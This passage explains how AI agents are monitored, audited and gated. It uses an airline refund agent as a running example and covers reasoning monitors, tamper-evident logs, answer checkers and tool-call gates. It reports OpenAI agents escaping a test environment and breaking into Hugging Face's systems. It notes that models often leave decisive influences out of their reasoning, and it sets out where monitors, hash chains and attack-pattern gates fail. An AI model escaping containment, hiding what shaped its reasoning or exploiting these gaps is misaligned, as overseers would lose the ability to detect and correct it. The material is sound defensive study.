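A developer could try to reward reasoning for being informative rather than for looking clean. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes training that rewards reasoning for carrying information about the model's own output. The method needs no examples of good and bad behaviour, and no monitor that the model could learn to satisfy. It improved monitorability in all three test models, which had earlier been deliberately trained to make their reasoning harder to monitor. Because these cases were artificial,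 the results may not carry over to a model like Astra.

### A complete account or a useful signal

Reasoning text is most likely to fully explain a decision in long tasks that a model can't do without writing out intermediate results. If the refund agent had to add up 40 partial refunds, it might need to write the running total, and changing that total would change the result. Researchers at Anthropic tested this dependence by cutting reasoning short or inserting mistakes. According to Young, answers depended on the text much more in some tasks than in others.

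Even then, the written sum would not explain why the agent included a particular refund. A complete account would have to cover every influence, but models in the hint experiments often left out one that had been enough to change the answer. Complete accounts are becoming even less likely because Astra can do a growing range of tasks without writing any reasoning.

Incomplete reasoning can still help detect problems if it differs often enough between good and bad behaviour, which is what OpenAI's tests measure. Some evidence also suggests that models disclose more worrying influences more readily. In Young's experiment, models acknowledged hints about illicit access or the grader in nearly 80% of cases, but acknowledged hints that appealed to an expert or to consistency much less often. Young also cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and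 fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Anthropic's result of under 2% for rewarded hints is an important exception, because reward might lead a model to cheat.

Monitoring has also worked in practice. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment, more than 30 hours before the break-in. In September it flagged a live escape within 15 minutes. The replay was an easier test because its designers already knew about the incident. The system monitors tool use and the model's internal activity as well as its reasoning, so the alerts can't be credited to the reasoning alone.

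How much an auditor can conclude from silence depends on the model. Suppose the airline thinks there is a 50% chance that the friend's remark caused the refusal. Suppose also that the agent's reasoning mentions such a remark 25% of the time when it mattered and 5% of the time when it did not. If the reasoning does mention it, the probability rises to 83%. If it does not,

$$P(\text{remark mattered} \mid \text{no mention}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.75}{0.5 \times 0.75 + 0.5 \times 0.95} \approx 0.44,$$

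which is hardly lower than before. For a model that mentions such influences 90% of the time, silence would reduce the probability to about 10%. An auditor can therefore use a disclosure from either model, but can draw little comfort from the first one's silence.

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend monitoring reasoning alongside other safety methods because this monitoring is promising but imperfect and may be fragile. Astra's results support both monitoring reasoning and using other methods with it.

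### False alarms among a million actions

A monitor can score well in tests and still give its operators far more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor that catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones would raise 90 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
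|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| *Total* | *100* | *999,900* | *1,000,000* |

Fewer than one in a hundred alarms is for a harmful action. Reviewing every alarm for five minutes would take about 840 hours, and would still not catch the ten harmful actions that the monitor missed. Automatically blocking every flagged action would stop 111 harmless actions for each harmful one. Yet the monitor's g-mean² is 0.89, and would be the same if half of all actions were harmful, because the measure does not depend on how common harmful actions are.

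Reducing false alarms would greatly raise the share of alarms that are real, while catching the last ten harmful actions would barely change it. For half of the alarms to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one harmless action in 11,000.

OpenAI's simulation suggests that severe flags can be rare enough to review. The monitor flagged 0.063% of Astra's tasks at that level, so it would raise at most about 630 false alarms per million tasks. Milder flags covered 13.6% of tasks, or 136,000 per million, which is far too many for people to read. OpenAI reserves the highest level of severity for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. Outside deliberate tests of the monitor, every flag at that level so far has been a false positive.

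Companies can also use a monitor that is cheap to run first and a more thorough one on whatever it flags. If the second monitor has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first's, 81 real alarms and about 100 false ones remain. But two monitors that read the same reasoning will probably flag the same harmless but suspicious-looking passages. If the second monitor clears only 90% of the first one's false alarms, about 1,000 remain alongside the 81 real ones, so about one alarm in 13 is real.

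## What must be recorded for a decision to be audited

An auditor can read an agent's trace or its reasoning only if the operator kept them. Suppose the customer who asked for a refund on day 45 complains three months later. The airline has to establish what its agent did, whether a supervisor should have approved the refusal, and whose mistake it was. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes what the record must contain to answer these questions.

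### Accountability, auditability and auditing

*Accountability*, as they use the word, means that an auditor can determine whether a system followed its rules and who was responsible if it did not. *Auditability* means that the system produces and keeps enough trustworthy evidence to make this possible. *Auditing* means reconstructing the system's behaviour from that evidence. If the airline's agent were unauditable, even excellent auditors would mostly have to interview staff and guess what the agent did.

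Nian and colleagues claim that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This follows almost directly from their definitions, and it is narrower than it sounds. The customer can show that the refusal was wrong with just her receipt, the policy and the email, and the airline owes her the refund whichever component failed. But without a record, nobody can tell whether the agent misread the policy, an employee told it to refuse, or a supplier's update changed its behaviour, so the airline doesn't know what to fix.

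### The five parts of a verdict

Nian and colleagues write the result of an audit as

$$V = (s, c, \nu, r, \sigma),$$

where each part requires something different of the record.

| Part of the verdict | Condition | What the refund record needs |
|---|---|---|
| $s$, the action | Action recoverability | The refusal and the email, with their full contents |
| $c$, its context | Lifecycle coverage | Any retries, blocked attempts, approvals and handoffs |
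| $\nu$, compliance | Policy checkability | Every field that the airline's rules refer to |
| $r$, responsibility | Responsibility attribution | The chain from the tool that acted back to the person who started or authorized the work |
| $\sigma$, integrity | Evidence integrity | Protection against changes that nobody would notice |

Nian and colleagues measure the first condition with two numbers, because a log can list every action and still be of little use. *Action coverage* is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record. *Record fidelity* is the average share of the necessary fields that the record preserves for those actions. Suppose four actions matter in the refund case (retrieving the policy, looking up the booking, closing the request and sending the email), and an auditor needs the tool's name, the time, the input and the result for each. A log with only the names and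 times of all four actions has a coverage of 4/4 but a fidelity of 2/4. From it, the auditor could tell that the agent retrieved the policy, but not that the policy allowed 90 days.

The same action can be innocent or suspicious depending on its context. In the paper's example, a log shows that an agent queried customer records and then sent an email. It omits that a policy check blocked the first version of the email, that the agent reworded it, and that a person approved the second version. An auditor with only this log can't tell a clean run from one in which the agent got around a check.

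Nian and colleagues argue that each of the five conditions can fail while the other four hold. They also argue that other candidate conditions either fall under these five or, like privacy, limit how an operator may collect evidence. They acknowledge that they have no formal proof that the list is complete.

None of the five conditions requires the record to show what a decision was based on, so a record could meet all five and still not show where the refund agent got its figure of 30 days.

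### Rules that nobody can check

Suppose a supervisor must approve every refusal before the agent closes the request, but supervisors approve them in a chat program that the agent's log does not cover. Even if the log contains thousands of accurate entries, nobody can tell from it whether a particular refusal had the required approval.

Nian and colleagues state the general point as a proposition. Checking a rule $\pi$ against a record $L$ has three possible results: the system complied, it violated the rule, or the record does not settle the matter, which they write as $\bot$. Let $F_\pi$ be the set of fields needed to decide the rule, $S_\pi$ the steps that could supply them, and $\hat F(s)$ the fields that the record preserves for step $s$. If some field in $F_\pi$ is missing from $\hat F(s)$ for every step $s$ in $S_\pi$, then $\pi(L) = \bot$. The proof takes one line. Deciding the rule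 requires

$$F_\pi \subseteq \bigcup_{s \in S_\pi} \hat F(s),$$

and a field that is absent from every one of these sets is also absent from their union.

Nian and colleagues admit that the result is not deep, but it gives operators a practical way to design a log. They can write down the rules first, then list the fields each rule needs. Suppose the airline's log contains every tool call with its input and result, but shortens each email to "sent".

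| Rule | Fields needed | Result for the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve the policy before refusing | Tool names and times | Complied |
| Do not refuse requests made within 90 days | Purchase date, request date, decision | Violated |
| Get a supervisor's approval before refusing | Approver, time of approval | Undecidable |
| Do not send booking details to third parties | Recipient and text of the email | Undecidable |

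The airline can use its recorded entries to check whether two of its four rules were followed. Recording ten times as many entries of the same kind would not let it check the other two.

An approval field solves only part of the problem, because an empty field could mean either that nobody approved the refusal or that the software failed to record the approval. Nian and colleagues mention the same ambiguity for whole phases of a run and suggest marking explicitly when each phase begins and ends. The airline could similarly have the agent write "approval not requested" when it skips the approval step.

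The proposition is somewhat too strict for rules with conditions. If only refusals above €500 need approval and the record shows a €200 ticket, the agent complied whether or not anyone logged approvals, yet the rule is still undecidable under the definition. Having every field somewhere in the record is also not enough. If an agent refuses two requests in one run and the log lists an approver for only one, the approval field is present in the union, but an auditor can't tell whether the other refusal was approved.

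The framework covers only rules that a program can check mechanically, such as the 90-day rule, which can be written as a comparison of dates. It does not cover "Do not reveal information that could identify the customer", or "refuse only if the policy supports it" when the policy is ordinary prose. For these rules, a human or automatic judge must assess whether the evidence supports the decision, and either can make mistakes.

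### Protecting the record from changes

After a complaint, someone at the airline may have a reason to edit the log. Nian and colleagues grade protection against such edits on four levels. The last column gives a weakness that remains at each level.

| Level | Protection | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none | None | Anyone with write access can change an entry unnoticed |
| 1: append-only | The storage system does not allow anyone to delete or reorder entries | The entries themselves would not reveal a change |
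| 2: hash-chained | Each entry contains a code computed from the previous one | Someone can recompute all the later codes |
| 3: signed | A secret key signs the entries, and outsiders can verify the signatures | Whoever holds the key can sign a false version |

The codes in a hash chain come from a *hash function*, which turns a text of any length into a short string. Changing one letter of the text gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, use a standard function called SHA-256. They compute each entry's hash from its contents and the previous entry's hash, and start with the fixed word "GENESIS". For three entries $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$,

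$$h_1 = H(e_1, \text{GENESIS}), \qquad h_2 = H(e_2, h_1), \qquad h_3 = H(e_3, h_2).$$

The refund log might then look like this. The hashes are invented and cut to four characters; real ones have 64.

| Entry | Event | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Retrieved policy: 90 days | GENESIS | 7a1c |
| 2 | Refused request; approval not requested | 7a1c | e05b |
| 3 | Emailed customer | e05b | 42d9 |

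Suppose an employee changes entry 2 to "approved by supervisor". An auditor who recomputes the entry's hash gets, say, 91f3 instead of e05b, and knows that something is wrong. The employee could store 91f3 as the hash of entry 2, but entry 3 still has e05b as the previous hash. Correcting entry 3 changes its contents, so its hash becomes c6b8 instead of 42d9.

If the employee corrects this last hash too, the whole file is consistent again and passes the check. The forgery can then be detected only if someone has kept the original hash, 42d9, where the employee can't change it. With the chain, protecting this one short string is therefore enough to protect the entire log. Ojewale and colleagues suggest anchoring the log to an external timestamping service, which would protect the string.

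Signatures prevent an employee without the key from tampering with the log undetected, but the airline holds the key and could sign a rewritten log. A customer in a dispute with the airline is therefore better protected by a copy of the last hash kept outside the airline. Signing the log after the complaint is too late because, as Nian and colleagues note, a new signature cannot show that nobody altered the record earlier.

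Someone could also delete entry 3 undetected, because entries 1 and 2 still form a valid chain. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has truncated the log. However, replaying it detects entries cut from the end only if the auditor already knows the last hash or the number of entries.

An intact hash chain does not prove that the log is complete or true. If the agent sends an email by a route that the logging software does not cover, the chain stays intact. It also stays intact if the agent falsely writes "The policy allows 30 days", because a false note still gets a valid hash.

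An auditor can look for missing entries by comparing the log with a record that someone else keeps, such as the mail server's list of sent messages. If 1% of the agent's emails are missing from the log, a random sample of 300 emails has about a 95% chance of including at least one missing email, because $1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$.

Few systems offer even this imperfect protection. Nian and colleagues found it in only two of the existing approaches they compared, and Wang and colleagues found that few of the works they surveyed reported tamper-evident traces.

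### A scan of six agent projects

Nian and colleagues cite a scan of six open-source projects, including the programming agents OpenHands and SWE-agent, as evidence that current agents fall short. *Agent Audit* (2026) describes the scanner, which reads an agent's code and configuration without running the agent. It traces data into tools and looks for exposed credentials and excessive privileges. It produced 617 security findings and rated 269 of them (44%) critical. Most (64%) concerned tools that accept input from the model without checking it.

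Nian and colleagues treat these findings only as a proxy, reasoning that a project which neglects basic security is unlikely to keep trustworthy records. This is plausible, but the connection is loose, since a tool that accepts dangerous commands may still log each one accurately. Counting how many of the six projects record tool inputs, retries and approvals would have been more direct evidence.

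The number 617 is also uncertain. Only 134 of the findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. *AgentLens* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which presents a rival tool, treats such findings as unconfirmed candidates and reports that this scanner yielded no validated vulnerability in the agent platform Langflow. When Nian and colleagues ran a later version on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, it produced 680 findings and automatically classed 615 (90.4%) as likely false positives. Most of those arose because OpenClaw deliberately trusts its extensions, so the share may well be lower for the six projects.

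Nian and colleagues have better evidence that keeping good records is feasible. Another of their programs intercepts each tool call and writes a signed, chained record of it within milliseconds. It reliably identifies the component that acted, but not the chain of delegation behind the action. They acknowledge that all their evidence comes from their own tools and that they have not fully audited any deployed system.

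### Working out who wrote what without logs

Auditors sometimes don't have the logs. An employee may paste text from several agents into a report, which then reaches another company without a record of who wrote which part. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether an auditor can work out who wrote each part from the text alone.

Their method must be in place before the agents write anything. Each agent has a secret key that makes it slightly favour certain words, in a pattern that readers don't notice. An auditor with a list of the keys gives every token a score $x_j(a)$ for how well it fits the pattern of agent $a$, and averages the scores over a window of $w = 64$ tokens:

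$$f(t, a) = \frac{1}{w} \sum_{j=t}^{t+w-1} x_j(a).$$

The agent with the highest average probably wrote that stretch, and a change in which agent scores highest suggests that another agent took over. Windows of 16 tokens were noisier, and windows of 256 were much less accurate.

With four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. A method that compared each passage with a profile of each agent's text, without using an embedded signal, got 73% to 77% right. GPT-5 mini got 19% to 32% right when asked to work out which agent wrote what by reading the text.

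The researchers then turned to the harder question of which agent caused a failure. They used three procedures to have Llama 3.1 8B name the responsible agent in transcripts from Who&When, the collection of labelled failures.

| How the model read the transcript | Original transcript | Names removed, no keys | Names removed, authors recovered with keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 54% | 4% | 24% |
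| One step at a time | 35% | 0% | 22% |
| Halving it repeatedly | 44% | 0% | 22% |

These figures measure something different from the 82% to 87%, so the gap does not show how much harder authorship became to recover once the names were removed. Naming the culprit is difficult even with a complete transcript. The near-zero results without keys also make the method look better than it is, because the model had no names to choose from. An auditor who knew that four agents had taken part would be right 25% of the time by picking one at random.

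The method assumes that all the agents are honest and use their keys. Rewriting the text weakens the signal, and translating it into Chinese and back lowered token accuracy by more than five points. The method also cannot recover information that never appeared in the text. It might show that the refund agent wrote the refusal email, but not which policy the agent had retrieved or whether a supervisor had approved the decision.

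### Recording changes to the system

A trace of one refund case begins with the customer's message, but the cause of the decision may be earlier, such as a new model version that the airline installed the week before. The audit trail that Ojewale and colleagues propose covers this longer history, from the choice of a base model through training, testing and release to later incidents. It records human decisions and technical events in a single sequence. Each approval, and each waiver of a normal requirement, has its own entry with the person responsible, the reasons and any conditions.

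In one example, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Investigators need to know which model version, prompt and settings were live in that channel on that day, and who approved them. At many companies this information is scattered across code repositories, configuration files and emails. With an audit trail, investigators could find it by filtering one log by deployment identifier.

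Nian and colleagues say this proposal protects the evidence well, but object that its events cover the model's lifecycle and leave out tool calls, retries and delegation between agents. The objection is mostly fair, although the format allows operators to add such events. Ojewale and colleagues also describe how a stricter profile could require an approval entry before any release, which a program could check.

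The airline would need both kinds of record. The trace shows that the agent changed 90 days to 30, and the longer trail could show that such mistakes began after an update. The airline would also need the longer trail to replay the faulty step with the right model version and prompt.

Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source library to show that developers can add such a trail with few changes to their code. They have not yet tested whether auditors reach better conclusions with it, and they caution that a trail establishes the order of events but not their causes.

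### The logging duty in the EU AI Act

European law will require high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime, under the European Commission's *Article 12*. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. EU lawmakers have postponed this requirement. According to an updated copy of *Article 12*, it applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems under Annex I, which covers regulated products such as medical devices. An airline's refund agent would probably fall under neither annex.

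The article is much less specific than the five conditions. It lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must include the times of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For other systems it doesn't specify fields for approvals or delegation, and it doesn't mention hashes or signatures. A log that an employee could edit without being detected might therefore satisfy its wording.

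*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls do not meet Article 12's requirement if people and AI systems work together and nobody records who delegated what or how people exercised oversight. This is one interpretation of the requirement, which does not yet apply.

### Cost, privacy and access

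Detailed records take little storage. At roughly four bytes per token, a million traces as long as the web-search ones in TRAIL would take up about 1.1 terabytes, which fits on a single ordinary hard disk. Reading them is the greater burden, and Ojewale and colleagues accept that operators will need tools to filter and summarize millions of entries. Nian and colleagues suggest saving money by recording only what the rules require. This works for existing rules, but nobody can go back and add a missing field when a complaint raises a new question.

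Privacy is a more serious objection, because a complete record of the refund case contains the customer's messages and travel plans. European data protection law requires companies to keep no more personal data than they need. Nian and colleagues concede that they have not reconciled this requirement with detailed audit records.

The airline can partly solve this by keeping the customer's message in a separate, restricted store and putting only its hash in the log. It can then delete the message later without breaking the chain. Someone could recover a short text, such as a date of birth, by hashing every possibility until one matches, so the airline should add a long random number before hashing and delete that number along with the message. Once the message is deleted, any rule that depends on it becomes undecidable, so the airline should keep the message for at least as long as customers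 can bring claims. Ojewale and colleagues add that employers should not use such logs to watch their staff, and that every access to a log should be logged.

An airline may also keep excellent records but refuse to show them to anyone. Nian and colleagues cite earlier research on how often outside auditors lack the access they need. The evidence about an agent's decision may also be divided between companies, with the airline holding the tool calls, the model's supplier possibly holding the full reasoning, and a payment firm holding the transactions. Nian and colleagues leave some problems open, including how to reach a joint verdict when no company has the complete record.

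Ojewale and colleagues propose that companies publish signed references to their log entries, along with hashes and a few harmless details such as the model version. An outsider could then confirm that an entry exists and hasn't been changed, without seeing its contents. But checking compliance requires reading the contents. A published hash could show the customer that the airline had not rewritten its record of her refusal, but someone with the right to read the entry would have to check whether a supervisor had approved the refusal.

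## Checks made before an answer is shown or an action is carried out

Good records would let the airline discover, months later, that its agent wrongly refused a refund. A *gate* could prevent the refusal. It is a check that a draft answer must pass before the customer sees it, or that a proposed action must pass before a tool carries it out. A gate usually has to produce a result within seconds, and it has no known correct answer to compare against.

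### Checking a draft answer

In the simplest design, a model drafts an answer and a second component estimates whether the retrieved passages support it. The system then shows the draft, revises it or declines to answer. Filice, Haramaty and colleagues (2025), in *Generate but Verify*, call this task "Answering with Faithfulness", where faithfulness means support. Given a question $q$ and passages $P$, the system returns an answer $a$ and a verdict $v$, which is 1 if it judges that $P$ supports $a$ and 0 if not. They score the two outputs together:

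$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{approved answers with support}}{\text{all approved answers}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{approved answers with support}}{\text{questions that the passages can answer}}.$$

Suppose the airline's help desk receives 100 questions, and the passages can answer 80 of them. The model drafts supported answers to 64 of these, and the checker approves 60 of those drafts along with 6 unsupported ones. Precision is 60/66, or 91%, and recall is 60/80, or 75%. Even a perfect checker could not raise recall above 64/80, or 80%, because the model drafted no supported answer to the other 16 questions.

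Filice and colleagues tested six open models on about 11,000 short factual questions from three collections. The table gives F1 scores for four of the models. F1 combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100. For a "reasoned" draft, the model first had to explain how the passages related to the question.

| Method | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain draft, no check | 37.0 | 58.5 | 65.8 | 67.7 |
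| Plain draft, model may reply "don't know" | 29.3 | 55.1 | 69.8 | 71.8 |
| Plain draft, checked afterwards | 41.6 | 61.4 | 69.8 | 71.4 |
| Reasoned draft, no check | 56.7 | 61.9 | 66.4 | 67.7 |
| Reasoned draft, passages checked beforehand | 56.9 | 62.8 | 70.2 | 68.3 |
| Reasoned draft, checked afterwards | 59.0 | 64.5 | 70.8 | 72.5 |

Checking the finished draft worked better than checking beforehand whether the passages contained an answer. Checking the draft added between two and five points to every column, but better drafting added nearly 20 for the smallest model. The two large models did almost as well when they could reply "don't know". But a separate checker gives a score instead of a fixed verdict, so an operator who needs to avoid wrong answers can raise the threshold. The F1 scores for these checkers are slightly too high because they use the threshold that worked best on the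 test questions.

### What to do with a draft that fails

Filice and colleagues also tested ways to handle rejected drafts. One is to have the model answer from memory. On biomedical questions, half of which could not be answered from the passages, this raised accuracy by 10.4% for Llama 70B and 8.1% for Qwen 72B, but by no more than 3.1% for the four smaller models. On the other two collections, where more than 80% of the questions could be answered from the passages, most models gained little or nothing. This would be a bad option for the airline, because the model could replace an unsupported answer with the 30-day limit it learned from other airlines. A small model can instead pass the question to a larger one, which costs more, but only for the rejected drafts.

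A system could also generate new drafts until one passes, but this is risky for hard questions. Suppose the model gets a question wrong 90% of the time, and the checker passes 20% of wrong drafts and 90% of right ones. With a single attempt, the customer gets a wrong answer 18% of the time ($0.9 \times 0.2$), a right one 9% of the time ($0.1 \times 0.9$), and no answer the rest of the time. If the system keeps trying, and each attempt is independent, it will eventually show an answer, which will be wrong two-thirds of the time ($0.18/(0.18+0.09)$). An operator should therefore allow only one or two new drafts before the system declines to answer.

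### Should the gate test support or truth?

Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, argue that a gate should stop false claims, including those that a passage supports, and should let true ones through even if no passage supports them. Their method, FRANQ, estimates

$$P(\text{true}) = s\,t_1 + (1-s)\,t_0,$$

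where $s$ is the probability that the passages support the claim, $t_1$ is the probability that the claim is true if they do, and $t_0$ is the probability that it is true if they do not. An entailment model supplies $s$. For long answers, $t_1$ comes from the probability that the model gives to its words with the passages in its context, and $t_0$ from the same calculation without them. Labelled examples help convert these raw scores into probabilities.

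Suppose a reply mentions that Paris is the capital of France, and no passage contains this. Then $s$ might be 0.05 and $t_0$ 0.99. With $t_1 = 0.9$, the estimate is about 0.99 and the claim passes, whereas a gate that tested only support would block it.

On four collections of short questions, FRANQ identified false answers better than the support score alone. Across the four models tested, its area under the precision-recall curve ranged from 0.50 to 0.71, compared with 0.38 to 0.67 for the support score. A perfect score is 1, and guessing scores about the share of answers that are false. However, FRANQ's lead over the best rival method for each model was at most about 0.02. It also took 1.7 seconds per question in one test, where drafting the answer took 2.2 seconds.

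FRANQ's strongest result came from a test in which GPT-4o had rewritten half of the retrieved passages to include plausible errors, such as a changed date. Rejecting the answers with the lowest support scores was about as useful as rejecting answers at random, because the answering model had often copied the errors accurately from the passages. FRANQ did much better after Fadeeva and colleagues changed it to estimate $t_1$ from the model's memory as well.

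That change would do harm at the airline. Suppose the help desk correctly says that the limit is 90 days, with $s = 0.95$, but the model learned a 30-day limit in training and gives the 90-day claim a probability of only 0.05 without the policy. If $t_1$ depends on the passages and equals 0.9, the estimate is 0.86 and the answer passes. If $t_1$ is also computed without the passages, the estimate falls to 0.05 and the gate blocks a correct answer. A support check suits the airline better, because the airline's policy should override what the model learned in training.

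Some researchers want a check with a statistical guarantee. In *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026) select passages with conformal prediction, which uses past cases to set a threshold with a known error rate. They acknowledge that the guarantee does not hold in general, because it assumes that new cases are statistically interchangeable with the past ones. Whether they are depends on how the search program is set up.

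### When the checker makes the same mistakes

If 10% of drafts are wrong and the checker misses 20% of the wrong ones, then 2% of all drafts are wrong and still get through, because $0.10 \times 0.20 = 0.02$. A checker that shares the drafter's mistakes does worse. Suppose that half of the wrong drafts come from a misunderstanding that the checker shares, so it misses all of these, while still missing 20% of the rest. Its overall miss rate is

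$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.6,$$

and 6% of drafts are wrong and get through, three times as many as before.

If the same model drafts and checks an answer, it is likely to make some of the same mistakes in both steps. For example, a model that expects airlines to allow 30 days might misread the policy when drafting and again when checking. In the experiment by Filice and colleagues, the two largest models checked their own drafts and their scores still rose by four to five points, so they evidently did not repeat every mistake. But the experiment did not measure how much more an independent checker would have caught.

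To learn how often the checker misses real mistakes, the airline would have to test it on mistakes its own help desk had made. A test with planted errors could give a much better result than one with real errors, as it did for classifiers that search agents' traces. The airline could also have a model from another company check the answers, or have an ordinary program compare dates. None of this helps if the policy file is out of date, because every checker that reads it will approve the same outdated answer.

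### Fixed rules on tool calls

A wrong answer can be corrected in a later message, but an agent's payment or deletion may be final. Gates for actions therefore sit between the model and its tools. *AgentSpec* (2025) introduces a small language for writing rules that such a gate enforces. Each rule has a trigger, conditions and an enforcement step, such as asking the user to confirm. The airline might write:

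- **Trigger:** the agent is about to close a refund request as refused.
- **Condition:** the customer made the request within 90 days of purchase.
- **Enforcement:** stop the call and send the case to an employee.

This rule stops the refusal on day 45 even if the agent gets the policy wrong. According to Nian and colleagues, AgentSpec's checks take only milliseconds. But the program must read the purchase date from the booking system. If it instead relies on a field in which the agent has written "15 days past the limit", it will let the mistaken refusal through. Someone also has to update the rule whenever the policy changes, and the rule doesn't catch errors that its author did not foresee.

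Rules can also look for signs of an attack. Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, describe a gate that intercepts each tool call and works in three stages:

1. It collects all the text in the call's arguments, including text hidden up to 32 levels deep, and treats the call as suspicious if there is too much to read.
2. It compares the text with 22 patterns typical of attacks or leaks, such as a database query with a second command attached.
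3. It checks the call against the operator's policies, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to decide.

In a trial, Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a collection the researchers had compiled from known techniques. It also wrongly stopped 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, negligible next to the second or more a model usually takes to respond.

The gate blocked all 48 attacks, but this result is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 6%, even for attacks like those tested. If the gate misses a share $m$ of such attacks and the cases are independent, it will block all 48 with probability $(1-m)^{48}$, which is about 5% for $m = 6\%$. Only two of the 48 attacks involved sending stolen data out of the system, and by the same 5% threshold, blocking both is compatible with missing as many as 78% of such attacks.

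The trial gives no limit for new kinds of attack. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that fixed patterns may miss unfamiliar variants. In a different test, a pattern filter in another gate, described in *Governed MCP* (2026), caught only about 13 of 50 adversarial prompts, although that gate has five other layers.

All six false alarms came from legitimate database queries containing "OR", which also appears in a common attack. The gate might wrongly stop an agent far more than 1.2% of the time if the agent often writes such queries, and hardly ever if it never writes them.

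Aegis would probably allow the wrongful refusal, because closing a refund request doesn't look like an attack. The airline could add a policy requiring every refusal to include a passage from the refund rules. Aegis policies are written in JSON Schema, a format for testing the structure of data, so the policy could check that the passage is there but not whether it justifies the refusal.

### Review by another model

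A language model can judge requests that no rule covers. Nian and colleagues describe AGrail, a 2025 system in which several models cooperate to refine the safety checks while the agent is in use. A model reviewing an agent's actions might flag an attempt to email a customer's travel plans to a stranger, even if no rule mentions travel plans. But it can make the same mistakes as the agent, and if both read the same documents, an instruction hidden in them could mislead both.

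Several gates combine the two approaches and use a model only for unclear cases. *AgentTrust* (2026) has 170 rules and reached the right verdict in 95% of 300 scenarios written by its developers. It reached 97% with four optional rules that the developers describe as being for benchmark compatibility, so a small change to the rules can noticeably improve a score on a known set of cases. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of such defences, describes Agent-Sentry, which learns what normal runs look like and flags departures from them. This helps against attacks, but if the refund agent has applied a 30-day limit since its first day, Agent-Sentry would learn to treat wrongful refusals as normal.

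*Parallax* (2026) reports results for the same gate at two settings, which shows what extra strictness can cost.

| Gate | Attacks stopped | Harmless cases wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 48 of 48 | 6 of 500 calls |
| Parallax, default setting | 277 of 280 | 0 of 50 calls |
| Parallax, strictest setting | 280 of 280 | 18 of 50 calls |
| Agent-Sentry | 94.3% | 4.9% of runs |

The three attacks that got past the default setting were ambiguous actions, such as deleting a temporary file, that the reviewing model had rated low-risk. Stopping them too meant blocking more than a third of legitimate calls. These rows can't be used to rank the gates, because each gate faced different attacks. Agent-Sentry's false alarms are also counted per run, and a run contains many calls. If Aegis had an independent 1.2% chance of wrongly stopping each call, it would interrupt about 21% of 20-call tasks.

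### Controlling which data may influence an action

Another type of gate follows information through the agent's work. Wang and colleagues include CaMeL and Fides among these defences, which track how untrusted data spreads. In outline, such a gate works as follows:

1. It labels each input with its source, such as "policy" or "customer's message".
2. Anything computed from an input inherits that input's labels.
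3. Before a tool call, it compares the labels on each argument with a rule, for instance that the refund limit may come only from the policy.

This directly controls what can influence an action, whereas the other gates examine only the proposed action and its justification. If the refund agent took its 30-day limit from the customer's remark about her friend, the limit would carry the label "customer's message", so the gate would stop the refusal.

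The agent had both the message and the policy in its context when it wrote its note, so a cautious gate has to attach both labels. The gate would then also stop an agent that had correctly written "90 days". The airline can avoid this by having a separate model read only the policy and return a single number, so that the customer's remark can't affect the limit.

The model's memory still can, because training data is not an input that the gate can label. The gate also does not detect when the model misreads a trusted document.

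To evaluate any defence against planted instructions, researchers must first decide which calls the instructions caused. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) normally counts a call as malicious if it uses a function from the attacker's task, comes after the tool result that contains the planted text, and does not also occur when the agent does the task without the attack. The last condition resembles removing a document to see whether the answer changes. It has a similar weakness to a single replay, since a call might be missing from the comparison run by chance.

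### The refund refusal at a gate that demands evidence

Suppose the airline adds a check that blocks the agent from refusing a refund unless it quotes the policy passage it relied on. On day 45, the agent asks to close the request as refused.

1. The agent submits its decision and quotes "Customers may request a refund within 90 days of purchase."
2. The gate looks for these exact words in the current policy and finds them. If the agent had invented a passage about 30 days, the gate would stop it here.
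3. The gate gets the purchase date from the booking system and calculates that 45 days have passed.
4. An entailment model receives the passage and the 45 days, and judges whether they justify refusing the request. They do not, so the gate blocks the refusal.

The last step could still go wrong, because an entailment model may handle numbers badly. It would be safer to have the model extract only the limit and let an ordinary program compare 45 with 90.

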